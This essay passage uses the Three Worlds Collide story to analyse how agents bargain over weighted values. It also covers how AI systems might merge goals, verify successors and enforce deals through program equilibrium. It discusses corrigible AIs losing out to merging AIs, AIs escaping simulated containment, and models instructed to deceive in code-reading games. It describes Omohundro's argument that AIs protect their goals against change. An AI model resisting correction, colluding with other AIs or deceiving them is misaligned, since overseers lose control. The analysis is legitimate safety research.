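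None of this would help the humans or the Babyeaters much. The Superhappies would change other species because they value the change itself, not to get a better deal, and they get 1.0 for it in the table. A threat-resistant rule ignores harm that a party would inflict only as leverage, so the harm from the Superhappies' changes stays in the disagreement point. The rule would protect the Superhappies from a human crew that threatened to blow up a star to get better terms, which seems the wrong way round if the rule was meant to protect the weak.

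A dishonest party can also exploit the distinction. If B can alter its own values, it can make itself enjoy using the weapon, and saying it will use the weapon then no longer counts as a threat.

### Power and equality

Nobody would need weights if everyone wanted to do whatever is best and would eventually agree on what that is. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* rejects two arguments for expecting this convergence, one from present moral agreement and one from past moral progress. The Babyeaters would be a hard case even for an optimist about convergence, since they have thought about their way of life at length and written poetry defending it.

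Brian Tomasik argues in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that the weights will depend on power, whether people like it or not. A faction with probability p of winning a fight can expect a fraction p of its maximum payoff from fighting, so it has no reason to accept less. Even if individuals care equally about every creature, the final bargain will give the strong more of what they want. Tomasik cites the political scientist James Fearon, who observed that two states with perfect information should always prefer to negotiate a split that roughly matches their odds of victory rather than go to war.

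His worked example returns to the deep ecologists and the animal welfarists, now with an 80 per cent chance of victory for the ecologists. Each side rates total victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so fighting has an expected value of 80 for the ecologists and 20 for the welfarists. Because each side can give way on what it cares about least, the ecologists can get up to 100 − w²/100 when the welfarists get w. Nash's rule gives the ecologists about 89 and the welfarists about 33. The welfarists therefore get more than their 20 per cent and gain more from the deal than the ecologists do, although they start from a much lower point.

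In Tomasik's account, an agent can gain leverage from what it can offer as well as from its power. Suppose a paperclip maximiser is twice as strong as a staple maximiser, so two thirds of the resources would go to paperclips. Then somebody finds a way to make staples with paperclips inside them. The staple maximiser has no reason of its own to include the paperclips, but it can now offer to do so in return for more than a third of the resources.

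He also admits that power is hard to measure because it changes. He wouldn't make early compromises on behalf of the movement to reduce wild-animal suffering, which is small now but might grow, just as the founders of a start-up might refuse to sell too soon. By this reasoning, the humans should settle quickly and the Superhappies should stall, because the Superhappies' ship doubles in size every thirty-five hours and would be nearly 800 times as large after two weeks at that rate. The Lady 3rd still asks Akon to hurry, because the children matter more to her than a better bargaining position.

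Her terms don't look power-weighted in other ways either. If humans and Babyeaters have equal weights, the offer has a higher weighted sum than imposition only when the Superhappies have less than about 64 per cent of the total weight. A species almost certain to win would claim much more than that.

Tomasik points out that with more than two parties, some of them may do better by making a separate bargain. The humans and Superhappies could do this by dropping the clause that requires both of them to eat infants. That clause exists only to compensate the Babyeaters, who couldn't prevent its removal, and the humans would welcome the change. The clause survives because the Superhappies insist on it. Nobody bargaining purely from strength would have included it.

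Tomasik's argument is persuasive as a prediction about selfish agents. It is weaker as a reason to think the resulting weights are right, and he doesn't really claim that they are. A deal that weights each party's goals by its chance of winning is better than a war at the same odds, but that doesn't make the weights right, just as a ransom isn't fair merely because paying it is better than refusing.

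The case for equal weights is strongest where the parties cannot fight. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) considers civilisations so far apart that they will never meet, so the odds of winning a war can't set the weights. If they reason alike, one that takes distant strangers' values into account makes it more likely that some of those strangers do the same. Oesterheld argues that to get the full benefit, they should all maximise the same impartially weighted sum of everyone's utilities.

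*Babyeater's Dilemma*, a post named after the story, gives a numerical example of a similar case. In it, humanity has worked out that advanced civilisations are equally likely to have any of ten utility functions. For each function, one strategy scores 10 by that function and 1 by each of the other nine. A compromise strategy scores 3 by all ten. If every civilisation cares about what happens in the others but follows its own strategy, the average score by any one function is 1.9, because one civilisation in ten scores 10 and the rest score 1. If they all compromise, the average is 3.

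Equal treatment is easy to accept in this example because the ten functions are equally common. If a fraction p of all civilisations held one of them, those civilisations would average 10p + (1 − p) = 1 + 9p when every civilisation pursued only its own goals. This average exceeds 3 if p is greater than two ninths. If a quarter of all civilisations shared a value system, they would therefore want either more weight or no deal, and their numbers could give them bargaining power even without weapons.

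### Counting heads

Equal weighting also requires deciding what to count. The table gives each species one column, however many members it has. If every individual counted equally instead, a species could increase its weight by breeding, and an AI could do so by running more copies of itself.

Copying every party the same number of times doesn't affect the commenter's rule from the previous discussion of threats, but copying only one party changes the result. If the Superhappies count as two parties, leaving everyone alone scores −4, the offer −2.5 and imposition −4. The offer now wins, although nobody's values have changed. Counting by species avoids this problem, but a species could then split into many sects and ask for each to be counted separately.

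Counting individuals would help the Babyeater children most. The Babyeaters' 1.0 for being left alone is the adults' score. One reader worked out that if each adult eats about ten children a year and digestion takes a month, nearly half of the species is dying in severe pain at any time. Suppose that adults make up 55 per cent of the count and children about to be eaten make up 45 per cent, and that those children would rate being left to their parents at 0 and being spared at 1. The species then scores 0.55 if it is left alone and 0.67 under the offer. By this count, the offer is good for the Babyeaters, and the humans are the ones who should object. The children's scores are guesses, and a utility function alone can't justify comparing them with the adults' scores. But leaving the children out gives them a weight of zero, which is a much worse guess.

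*Combining individual preference utility functions* raises a related worry that simply adding up preferences can give a majority too much power over how everyone else lives. It suggests either ignoring all preferences about other people, which would also remove most preferences about culture and society, or ignoring only hostile ones, such as wanting somebody to suffer. Under the first option, the Superhappies' objection to human pain would no longer count, and the children would have to rely on their own preferences being counted.

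The second would be harder to apply to the Babyeaters than it sounds. They don't hate their children, and they may not want them to suffer as such. They want a sacrifice, and the suffering comes with it. The post mentions a milder form of this difficulty, which is how to separate wanting higher status from wanting others to have lower status.

The number of species matters as well as their size. A reader of *Three Worlds Decide* asked what would happen if the Superhappies kept meeting species that all pulled their values in the same direction. Suppose that at each meeting the newcomer gets half the weight and everyone already in the merger shares the other half. After two meetings, the last species to join has half the weight and the two founders have a quarter each, so arriving late is an advantage. Resetting to equal shares at every meeting removes this advantage, but after ten species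 have merged, each has only a tenth. The Lady 3rd calls her plan a starting point for negotiation but doesn't say what would happen if a fourth species turned up.

### Honesty and strength in the story

Most of these schemes assume that the parties report their values truthfully. The Superhappies say they won't lie, and the Lady 3rd makes this a condition even of acquiring a sense of humour. If she is telling the truth about this, she can't exaggerate how much her people dislike human pain. Humans can exaggerate their values, so Akon could have told her that humans hold embarrassment sacred.

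She doesn't rely entirely on what Akon says, though. When he warns her that others might decide differently, she replies that his options are unlikely to be exactly balanced, "whatever your inability to admit your own preferences". She seems to treat what humans say they want as weak evidence and what they choose as better evidence. This would make her harder to fool, but it also lets her overrule people who mean what they say.

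In the ending where humanity avoids the change, the crew escape partly by deceiving the Superhappies. The Lord Pilot tells the president of Huygens that they arranged for the aliens to hear a plausible lie, and that the aliens aren't very good at deception. An honest species that bargains with a dishonest one reveals its real position without learning the other's. By the end of the story, the Superhappies have good reason to discount whatever the next species tells them about its values.

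Akon has the impression that the Superhappies would have proposed the same terms even if they had not been stronger. The numbers are some evidence for this, since a species sure of victory could have had 1.0 and asked for 0.8. The infant-eating clause is further evidence. But strength decided what happened to anyone who refused. Just before the Superhappies destroy the Babyeater ship, the Lady 3rd asks Akon whether humans are allied with the Babyeaters. He says no, the Superhappies fire, and she explains that her ship "owed them nothing and promised them nothing". Her question suggests that a different answer might have saved the ship and its crew, though her plan included the Babyeaters' values either way.

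## What two AI systems would need in order to merge

Agreed weights are of little use if either party can ignore the agreement later. Suppose country A would conquer country B with probability 0.9, and both would like to avoid a war. They could roll a ten-sided die and let B stay independent if it shows a 10. But if nobody can enforce the result, A can invade even if it loses the roll. B would then have to win the roll and also survive the invasion, which lowers its chance of staying independent from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, so it has little reason to agree to the roll.

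A values handshake would solve this because once the paperclip AI and the thumbtack AI have become one successor, neither is left to break the deal by invading the other. The remaining risk is that one of them cheats before the merger, while each still has its own goals and weapons.

### From first contact to a single successor

The two AIs first have to learn each other's goals. If the paperclip AI keeps its goal in a separate file, it can show the other AI that file, but it can also show a fake one. It might not have an accurate description of its own goals to show.

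The two AIs then have to agree on how much weight to give each goal. If the weights depend on who would win a war, as in Alexander's version, secrets make agreement harder. Suppose the thumbtack AI has found a flaw in the paperclip AI's defences. It could claim a larger weight, but proving the flaw exists would let the paperclip AI fix it. Even if the paperclip AI promised in advance to grant a larger weight if some neutral test confirmed the claim, hearing the claim would give it a reason to start looking for the flaw.

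Next, the AIs build the successor. This sounds easy if each AI's goal is a formula, because the successor's goal can be a weighted sum of the two. It is much harder if the successor has to learn its goals through training, since it could end up pursuing something neither AI wanted. The AIs would then face the same problem human developers face now. The AIs can also predict a simple successor more easily than one as complicated as themselves, so they may have to choose between a successor they can verify and one as capable as they are.

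Dai thought merging made verification easier. An existing AI can display one program while running another, but two merging AIs can both watch their successor being built from the first component onward. They would look for things like a hidden instruction to stop making thumbtacks after a thousand years. By watching, they learn what code the successor contains, but they still have to work out what that code will do.

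Dai also noticed a problem for minds that rewrite themselves to share one goal and rely on a trusted third party to check the result. Each merger reduces the number of separate groups, and when only two are left, there is no third party to check them.

Finally, the parents hand over their resources. Neither wants to go first, because the other might not follow. They can reduce this risk by programming the successor with a fallback. If only the paperclip AI hands over its factories, the successor acts exactly as the paperclip AI would have, so the paperclip AI loses nothing by going first. The parents could also hand over their resources a little at a time. But neither method detects an AI that hides a factory or a spare copy of itself. The successor would then spend its resources on both goals while the hidden copy worked for only one.

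### If coordination became cheap

In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai argued that AIs will probably be able to coordinate far more easily than humans, and on a larger scale, by combining their utility functions.

The economist Robin Hanson compared humans in a world of vastly more capable robots to retirees choosing a country to live in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mainly need the locals to respect their property. Hanson argued that if the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same laws they used with humans, they would have a reason to maintain those laws, and humans could live comfortably on their savings. Dai replied that AIs that can merge don't need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so humans would be relying on a legal system that nobody powerful had any use for. This is a serious problem for Hanson's argument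 if most powerful AIs merge, but AIs that couldn't merge would still need something like contracts and courts.

The other consequence is for safety, because a *corrigible* AI, which lets humans shut it down or change how it works, may be unable to merge with an AI that isn't corrigible. The successor would either allow this human control or not, so one parent would have to give up something its design may not let it give up. Dai therefore worried that corrigible AIs would be excluded from mergers and lose out to AIs that could merge. Corrigible AIs could still trade, with a human approving each deal, but they would have to spend resources on bargaining and enforcement that merged AIs would save.

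About six weeks later, in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai described a way to make coordination easier without combining anyone's goals. He suggested that copies of one artificial general intelligence, all loyal to the same person, could profitably run much larger parts of the economy than any company runs today. Millidge (2025) made a similar point about empires in a keynote to a workshop on the world after such systems arrive. A pharaoh who wants more land has to send a general, who may decide to take the throne himself. An AI could send a copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it.

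Millidge also noted that a signal would take minutes to cross a mind spread around a star, and that a colony several light years away would have to think for itself. The colony's goals might drift from those of the mind that sent it, so even an AI with no rivals might hesitate to expand too far.

Copies might also be less united than this suggests. In *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?*, a question posted on LessWrong in 2023, one participant imagined billions of digital copies of the mathematician John von Neumann on servers around the world and asked what would happen if they decided they should be in charge. The original poster doubted that the copies would decide anything together and expected most of them to end up working for whichever group of humans they dealt with most.

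### AIs without explicit utility functions

A thought experiment can give a paperclip AI a file that contains its goal, but large language models, which learn to produce text from huge amounts of human writing, have no such file. Whatever preferences they have are spread across the billions of numbers in a neural network. The person who asked the 2023 question concluded that saying such AIs could merge their utility functions is not much better than saying humans could. Inspecting each other's code would not help them much either, because it would be like two people trying to cooperate by studying each other's brain scans.

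Dai replied that the AIs wouldn't need to write their utility functions down as formulas. They could find the part of each network that evaluates outcomes, and build a successor that maximises a weighted average of the two parts' outputs. If an AI's goals were too entangled with the rest of it for this to work, Dai argued, AIs with separable goals would benefit from merging and outcompete it. This argument assumes that AIs with separable goals can be about as capable as those without. Nobody knows whether this is true, and the most capable systems so far have come from training large networks without that separation.

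A more promising route, which doesn't require utility functions, is for the AIs to negotiate and jointly build a successor whose values are a compromise between theirs. Each parent has to judge only whether the successor would serve it better than no deal. For example, they might train a new system together, with each parent scoring the system's behaviour in thousands of situations until both were satisfied. The nearest human equivalent is having children, and noble families did sometimes arrange marriages to end a feud. But human parents usually keep their property for as long as they can, and they cannot easily specify a child's values in advance.

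Joint construction makes a successor easier to build but harder to verify. Its parents could read its goal if it were a sum of two formulas, but they must judge a trained system mostly by its behaviour, which may change once it controls two civilisations' resources. They could run it in a simulated world first. The 2023 question also considered this, and pointed out that AIs would find it hard to keep another AI safely inside a simulation for the same reasons that humans would.

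One reply in that discussion was that sufficiently intelligent AIs will recognise the value of coordination and find a way around the obstacles. But they will also recognise the value of cheating, and their intelligence will help them do it. They will get better at both telling and detecting lies, and it isn't obvious which skill will improve faster.

Coordination could be harder for AIs than for humans. A person has only one body, so a court can jail them for breaking an agreement, but a program can copy itself to another country in seconds. Humans also share most of their psychology, so they can predict one another fairly well. Two AIs of different designs might have much less in common than a human and a Babyeater.

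Those who expect AIs to coordinate easily answer that designers can search a much wider range of minds than evolution has produced. They argue that some of those minds will be unusually good at making binding deals, and that competition will favour them. This seems plausible in the long run, but it suggests that mergers would improve gradually, with clumsy and partial ones long before perfect ones. Another participant in the 2023 discussion thought that AIs with simple goals would find merging easier. If so, AIs with goals that humans would want them to have would be at a disadvantage, because any such goal is much more complex than one like making paperclips.

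### Program equilibrium

AIs that cannot merge might still keep a deal if they can read each other's code. The game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced *program equilibrium* in 2004. Each player submits a program that receives the other player's program as input and then chooses an action on the player's behalf. The programs are in equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

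In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 2, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other gets nothing. Ordinary players both defect. Suppose instead that each player submits this program: "Cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise defect." The programs match, so both cooperate and each player gets 3. A player who submitted anything else would face a program that defects and get at most 2, so neither has a reason to switch, even though there is no later round in which to punish a defector.

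A player who promises to cooperate can usually still defect when the time comes. If each player instead acts through a program that the other's program can read, a player can break the promise only by changing the program, and the other program will react to the change. This works only if the program shown is the one that runs, which two AIs meeting for the first time would find hard to prove.

Checking for an identical program is also fragile, since one extra space is enough to prevent cooperation. Cousin it, in *AI cooperation in practice*, described a more flexible method, in which each program searches for proofs about the other before it chooses. A simple program of this type cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate with it. Two such programs will cooperate if they search for long enough, rather than each waiting for the other and defecting. This follows from a result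 in logic called Löb's theorem. If a formal system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", the system can prove the statement itself. Let the statement be that both programs cooperate. If it had a proof, each program would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. Anyone reading the two programs can prove this, so by Löb's theorem the statement has a proof, which the programs find before cooperating.

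Program equilibrium enforces a deal, but the players still have to bargain over who gets what. For example, two programs with access to the same random number could cooperate three quarters of the time and let player 1 exploit player 2 the rest of the time. Player 1 would average 3.5 and player 2 would average 2.25. Player 2 would have no reason to submit a different program, because mutual defection would give it only 2.

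Inspection also has to be quite accurate before cooperating is the better choice. Suppose one player cooperates only if it expects the other to cooperate, and it reads the other's program correctly with probability q. A program that cooperates then scores 3q on average. A program that defects scores 5 if the first player misreads it and 2 otherwise, an average of 5 − 3q. Cooperating is better only if q is above five sixths, or about 83 per cent.

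### What language models did in 2025

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested how well language models can predict what a strategic program will do from its code. The researchers asked each model whether each of 239 human-written programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. Random guessing would be right about half the time. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers removed comments and replaced informative class names, and 84 per cent when they scrambled every name in the code. All the models did worse on programs that made random choices.

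These scores are just above 83 per cent, but the comparison makes the models look better than they are, because the programs came from a public library and nobody had written them to fool a reader.

The researchers then had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. They told some copies to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, and some to use deception where it helped. Each match had ten rounds of programming, and in each round the two programs played a game for ten turns. Before writing a new program, a model could study its opponent's previous one, and the programs could also read each other's code while playing.

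The deceptive players tried to exploit opponents most often, and were the only ones to write many programs that seemed designed to mislead. Surprisingly, they still did not beat their opponents by much. The cooperative players lost some points to the other types but wrote a lot of defensive code. All types relied on reading the opponent's code mainly in the first round. After that, they mostly adapted to the opponent's earlier moves, much as human players would.

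Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated a population in which the more successful types spread. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative players was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In a second game, where players move around a grid and can take coins that lower their opponent's score, the pure score-maximisers took over completely. Being able to read code therefore made cooperation possible but not typical.

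The experiment is still far from a merger. The players read short Python programs but could not see the neural networks that wrote them. The researchers also guaranteed that the code shown was the code that ran. A model could write a cooperative program in one round and a treacherous one in the next, and before merging, each AI would need to know which kind the other preferred.

To find out what language models prefer, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and had 23 models choose between two at a time. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers. They then fitted a utility function to the choices, giving each outcome an average utility and a variance to allow for inconsistent answers. For example, if two outcomes are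 one unit apart on average and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should pick the one with the higher average about 84 per cent of the time.

Larger models fitted a utility function better. One sign of incoherence is a cycle, in which a model prefers a parrot to a car, a car to a holiday, and a holiday to a parrot. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options, but the largest models produced one less than 1 per cent of the time. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. The researchers could also estimate utilities from the models' internal activity, and did so more accurately for larger models.

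If these results hold up, an AI could learn another AI's goals without finding a goal file, by asking thousands of questions and fitting a utility function to the answers. This might even reveal more than the other AI would admit. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny such preferences if asked directly. In a rough version of giving a successor the agreed values, they also changed a model's utilities to match those of a simulated citizens' assembly, and the change carried over to new scenarios.

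The results have limits that matter for merging. The models had to answer A or B, so they couldn't say that they didn't care, and their choices had no consequences for them. Even the museum question only compares one statement with another. A model could consistently say it prefers a world with more parrots and never do anything to bring one about. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), also found that the cultural preferences of leading models were unstable when the researchers changed how they presented the questions, so an AI would be unwise to give up half the universe based on such answers.

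Consistent answers also don't show that a model has one set of goals it would pursue as an agent, or that it could recognise a successor with the same goals. Millidge points out that engineers can already average the numbers inside two neural networks or combine their outputs. But the engineers decide to do this, usually to get a more capable model, and averaging two networks does not combine their values in a proportion the networks have agreed on.

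### Sharing thoughts and taking the offer on trust

The Superhappies would find much of this easy among themselves. They can share thoughts directly, so two who wanted to compromise could examine each other's values and check afterwards whether the change had worked. Millidge expects AIs to have a similar advantage. They could send one another their internal states, which he calls "full-on telepathy", while humans have to compress their thoughts into speech.

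Akon can't inspect the Lady 3rd's values. He has only her words, passed through translation software, and the Superhappies would design and carry out the changes to humanity themselves. Even if they let him check everything, he couldn't confirm that a compromise between the three species was fair, because he has no complete description of what humans value. Two AIs with readable goals could at least compare their successor's goals with the ones they had contributed.

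He could have asked the Superhappies to go first. If they had acquired a sense of humour and started making art before anyone altered a human, he would have had some evidence that they keep their word and know how to change a mind without ruining it. They might well have agreed, since they were so much stronger that they would have lost little by going first.

The Superhappies' strength is also a reason to believe them, because a species that can impose whatever it likes gains little by lying about its terms. But their strength is evidence only of honesty, and Akon also needs them to be competent. The Lady 3rd is baffled that humans have kept their pain, which is a reason to doubt the Superhappies' competence.

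## Whether a blend preserves what each party cares about

The Lady 3rd would let the Babyeaters go on hunting and eating their young. The young would still run, scream and object, and would lack only self-awareness. This might give the Babyeaters most of what they care about, or just a good imitation of it.

### Eating a child who was never aware

Whether the altered hunt preserves what the Babyeaters care about depends on what they value in the practice. If they value the eating itself, it satisfies them completely. If they value the rule that no parent may favour her own young, it does nearly as well, since everyone's young would face the same hunters. Their poem also praises heavy culling for speeding up evolution. A hunt before the children become self-aware would still remove slow runners, but it could hardly favour clever children over dull ones, so some of that selection would be lost.

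The altered hunt preserves the least if the point of hunting is to overcome one's love for a child. The adults would know that the creature begging them to stop had no idea what it was saying. They might still feel that they were giving something up, because parents can love an infant who isn't aware of anything yet, and humans grieve over miscarriages. But the Lady 3rd seems to expect the creature's lack of understanding to matter to them, since she would otherwise have no reason to supply the screams.

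Humans have successfully made substitutions like this. After the Romans destroyed the Temple in Jerusalem in 70 CE, Jews came to treat prayer as taking the place of animal sacrifice, and few people would now call their prayers an imitation of worship. But the Orthodox liturgy still asks God to restore the Temple service. Jews also developed the substitute themselves over generations, whereas the Babyeaters would receive theirs from strangers within weeks.

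One reader of *Three Worlds Decide* thought the Babyeaters had made a mistake when they began to value eating their young for its own sake, because it had only been a sensible means to an end when the tribe couldn't feed them all. If so, they would lose nothing of substance by giving it up. But the same argument would dismiss many human values. Friendship presumably evolved because allies helped people survive. Someone protected by a pension and a police force needs allies much less than his ancestors did, but he isn't making a mistake by still loving his friends.

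The compensation raises the same difficulty. Humans and Superhappies are supposed to eat infants so that the universe contains more of what Babyeaters call good. Another reader expected humans to be seriously depressed, at least at first, about killing their own children. A Babyeater would probably take this as a sign that the humans were doing it properly, and would be disappointed when they got used to it. The Superhappies can't become depressed on any scale, even temporarily, because they insist that their total pleasure must not fall significantly. They could eat as many infants as the Babyeaters wanted, but if the value lies in how much the sacrifice hurts the parent, they would be copying the act without what makes it good.

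### Love and achievement without pain

Humans can ask the same question about their side of the deal. A woman who has an epidural during labour doesn't love her baby any less, so bodily pain can accompany something valuable without being part of what makes it valuable. Achievement is a slightly harder case. People admire a marathon runner partly because she kept going when it hurt, and without pain that reason would disappear. But she would still have to train for months and could still lose. Chess players and mathematicians achieve a great deal without bodily pain. Achievement seems to need difficulty and a real chance of failure, and the Superhappies haven't asked humans to give up either.

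Love is more vulnerable, though the phrase "romantic troubles" is too vague to show how much. The Superhappies could end romantic troubles by making sure nobody ever turns anybody down. Being chosen would then mean very little, because nobody could refuse. Or they could leave people free to say no and make rejection painless. This is better, but if someone can lose the person he loves without minding, it's hard to see what his love consisted of. Grief over a death isn't on the Lady 3rd's list, and many widowed people would refuse a pill that stopped them missing a husband or wife.

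A reader of the same chapter described pain and pleasure as signals that we are on the wrong or right path, and saw some point in improving the signal. This fits a broken finger, where the pain is useful only because it gets the finger treated. It fits heartbreak less well, because heartbreak warns people off bad choices but also reflects how much somebody mattered, and a more accurate signal wouldn't replace that.

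The most important condition came from a reader who was otherwise fairly willing to accept the deal. He wanted a guarantee that making humans more like Babyeaters wouldn't damage human sympathy and compassion. Humans had asked for changes to the Babyeaters out of compassion. If the change to humans weakened that compassion, they would be content with the deal partly because they had lost their reason for making it.

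### Judging a change by the old values or the new

If an altered human looks back and finds nothing to complain about, that is weak evidence that the change was good, because almost any change could produce the same result if it also made the person content. For example, someone given a drug that made them want only to count bricks, and enjoy it enormously, would have no complaints either.

Judging a change by the old values rules out the drug, but it can be too strict. Many teenagers would be appalled by the adults they will become, and the adults are often right. A more sensible test considers all of the old values, including people's views about how they want to change. Most people are willing to let an argument, a novel or having a child alter what they care about, even when they can't predict the result. They usually aren't willing to let strangers do it just because the strangers have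 more advanced technology.

*[SEQ RERUN] Normal Ending* dates the ending in which humanity accepts to 4 February 2009. The title of that ending, *Last Tears*, reflects the view of people who are about to change, and people who had already changed might have chosen a more cheerful one.

Steve Omohundro explained in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) why a goal-directed AI would normally protect its current values. It would judge a proposed change to its goals by its current utility function, as it judges any other action. He imagined a book-loving agent that an arsonist wants to alter so that it enjoys burning books. After the change, it would destroy the books it now wants to protect, so it has a strong reason to prevent the change, however much it would enjoy the fires.

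People sometimes guard their values in the same way. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates and intends to give them to the peasants. He expects his ideals to fade, so he signs a document that gives the land away automatically and makes his wife promise never to let him revoke it, even if he begs.

Omohundro allowed some exceptions. An agent might have goals about its own goals, like a person who wants to become less jealous. An agent very short of memory might delete a part of its utility function that hardly ever affected its choices. And an agent might gain by visibly changing its goals, for example by acquiring a taste for revenge to deter attacks.

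Merging resembles the last case, because the agent gains from how the other party responds. In the earlier example with two regions, the paperclip AI expected 72 clips from a war and 100 from a merger. The merger is better by its current goal, even though the successor will also care about thumbtacks. In general, an agent should accept a change of goals when accepting has higher expected utility than refusing under its current utility function, even if it doesn't value the new goals.

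Akon could accept the offer on this basis if he expected something worse from refusing, even if he thought the altered humans would be a sad sight. The rule also shows why a promise of happiness afterwards may not persuade anyone. A paperclip AI wouldn't care how happy its successor was. Humans care about being happy, so the promise gives them some reason to accept, but they care about other things too.

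### The arithmetic of fragile value

In *Value Is Fragile*, published on 29 January 2009, the day before the first part of the novella, Yudkowsky argued that a future would contain almost nothing of worth unless its goals inherited human morals in detail. In his view, human value has many parts, and losing just one could ruin everything. For example, minds that never got bored might replay a single perfect experience for ever, and minds that lacked conscious experience might make great discoveries that nobody was there to enjoy. He added that not every loss would be this serious, but more than one could be.

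A toy model shows what this would mean for a blend. Suppose human value has ten components, each now at its full level of 1, and the total value is also 1. The effect of a loss depends on how the components combine.

| How the components combine | One cut to 0.1 | One lost entirely | All ten halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average** | 0.91 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| **Product** | 0.1 | 0 | about 0.001 |
| **Tenth root of the product** | 0.79 | 0 | 0.5 |
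| **Lowest component** | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Suppose humans divide space with another species and run their half entirely by their own values. If value is proportional to space, and humans see nothing good or bad in the other half, they get 0.5 in every row. Under the product rule, this is about 500 times as good as a blend that halves all ten components.

More generally, if a blend keeps each of n components at level b, the product rule gives it a value of bⁿ. A share s of space is better if s is greater than bⁿ. With ten components, the blend has to keep more than 93 per cent of each to be better than half of space. If three species would each get a third of space, it has to keep about 90 per cent of each of the ten. If value is instead the average of the components, the blend needs to keep only half of each in the first case and a third in the second.

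*Babyeater's Dilemma* also assumes that value adds up planet by planet, mainly to keep the problem simple, but the total value of dividing space can be negative for a species that hates what another does. If humans value their own half at 0.5 and the other half, full of dying Babyeater children, at −0.6, dividing is worth −0.1 to them, and even the blend worth 0.001 is better. Dividing therefore suits parties that have intricate values but can tolerate what their neighbours do.

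Yudkowsky's examples don't show that human values multiply in the way this comparison needs. He describes futures in which something valuable is missing entirely, and three of the four rules in the table give those futures a value of zero. Only the plain product also makes halving everything a disaster. So someone could agree with him about boredom and consciousness and still think that a world with half as much of everything would be worth about half as much.

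Ordinary lives suggest a mixture. Some people never fall in love, some can't hear music, and a few can't feel pain, and it would be absurd to say that their lives are worth a tenth of everyone else's. For these goods, the average seems closer to the truth. Consciousness is different, since a life without any experience would have no value to the person living it. Single lives are an imperfect test, though, because a deaf person lives among people who write and play music, and may care that music exists, while a species that lost music would have nobody left who remembered what it was for.

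The components that the Superhappies want to remove seem more like music than like consciousness. The rest of human life could still be worthwhile without embarrassment, for example. The bigger danger is that embarrassment might be connected to something that does make the rest worthwhile, such as caring what other people think.

Another argument that value is fragile depends less on how values combine than on how hard an agent pursues them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses it in an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. Suppose a utility function is slightly wrong but agrees with the right one about ordinary situations. A powerful optimiser will search far beyond those situations for whatever scores highest, and there the two functions may no longer agree. The highest-scoring outcome could then be no better by the right function than a random arrangement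 of matter. Carlsmith doesn't think the argument is airtight, and says its defenders would have to explain much more about when and why the two functions stop agreeing.

If the argument works, it applies differently to the two kinds of merger. The successor in a values handshake can maximise a weighted sum that contains each parent's utility function. Because it copies those functions exactly, a galaxy it devotes to thumbtacks will contain proper thumbtacks. The Lady 3rd wants to alter the values, so the results would be slightly wrong, at least by the standards of the people who held the originals. But she wants a world that is good enough for everyone, where nobody would search the universe for the highest possible score. People with slightly altered values who still have jobs, friends and arguments will probably create many of the same things they did before. This might not last if the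 new joint civilisation grew as fast as the Superhappies' ship and began to optimise everything it reached.

### When compromise is cheap

Some goals are easy to satisfy. If a species wants a long and pleasant life for each of its ten billion members, the first galaxy provides nearly everything it wants, and the thousandth adds almost nothing. Bostrom (2014), in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, calls such values *resource-satiable*. He suggested giving a superintelligence a mixture of goals as a fallback in case nobody works out how to give it exactly the right ones. For values that are easy to satisfy, getting some weight in the mixture may matter more than getting all of it. As long as the other goals are neutral at worst, he thinks the mixture risks only a "fractional dilution" of what humanity could have had.

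Suppose that humans can get 99 per cent of what they want from one galaxy out of a hundred, and that a paperclip AI values all hundred equally. If the AI gives the humans one galaxy and keeps the rest, both sides get 99 per cent of what they want. An equal division would give the humans less than one percentage point more and leave the AI with only 50 per cent.

Bostrom gives a more elaborate example in which humans have lost control and a paperclip maximiser holds 10¹¹ galaxies. Its designers at least gave it a secondary wish, for AIs elsewhere in the universe to build a small and very cheap object, which he calls a cookie. Its utility is roughly

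U = U₁ × (1 + 0.1 × U₂),

where U₁ measures paperclips and U₂ is the fraction of alien AIs that build a cookie. The other AIs can obtain influence over it by building cookies, and a few of them may use that influence to help humans. He supposes that they capture 1 per cent of the gains from this trade, that 1 per cent of them have human-friendly values, and that those values account for 1 per cent of their decisions. He concludes that a thousand galaxies would still go to humans.

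Bostrom's figure of 10⁹ galaxies seems to be ten times too high. Raising U₂ from 0 to 0.01 multiplies U by 1.001, so the AI should give up at most about 0.1 per cent of its galaxies, which is 10⁸. Humans would then end up with a hundred galaxies. The correction makes almost no difference to people whose goals are easy to satisfy, which rather supports his point.

He admits that some goals are different: if every additional happy mind is as valuable as the last, giving up half the galaxies means giving up half the value. But a single structure can sometimes serve two goals at once. He imagines someone who wants the world to be full of duck-like things but isn't sure whether "duck-like" means walking like a duck or quacking like one. Choosing one meaning at random risks getting everything wrong, so it's better to tell the AI to value both. It may then find something that does a fair amount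 of walking and quacking like a duck.

The Lady 3rd's version of the hunt is meant to be a structure of this kind. But Bostrom's duck-lover doesn't know what he wants and would be happy with either feature, whereas the Babyeaters know what they want. If they want a real sacrifice, something that only looks like one could be worth very little to them.

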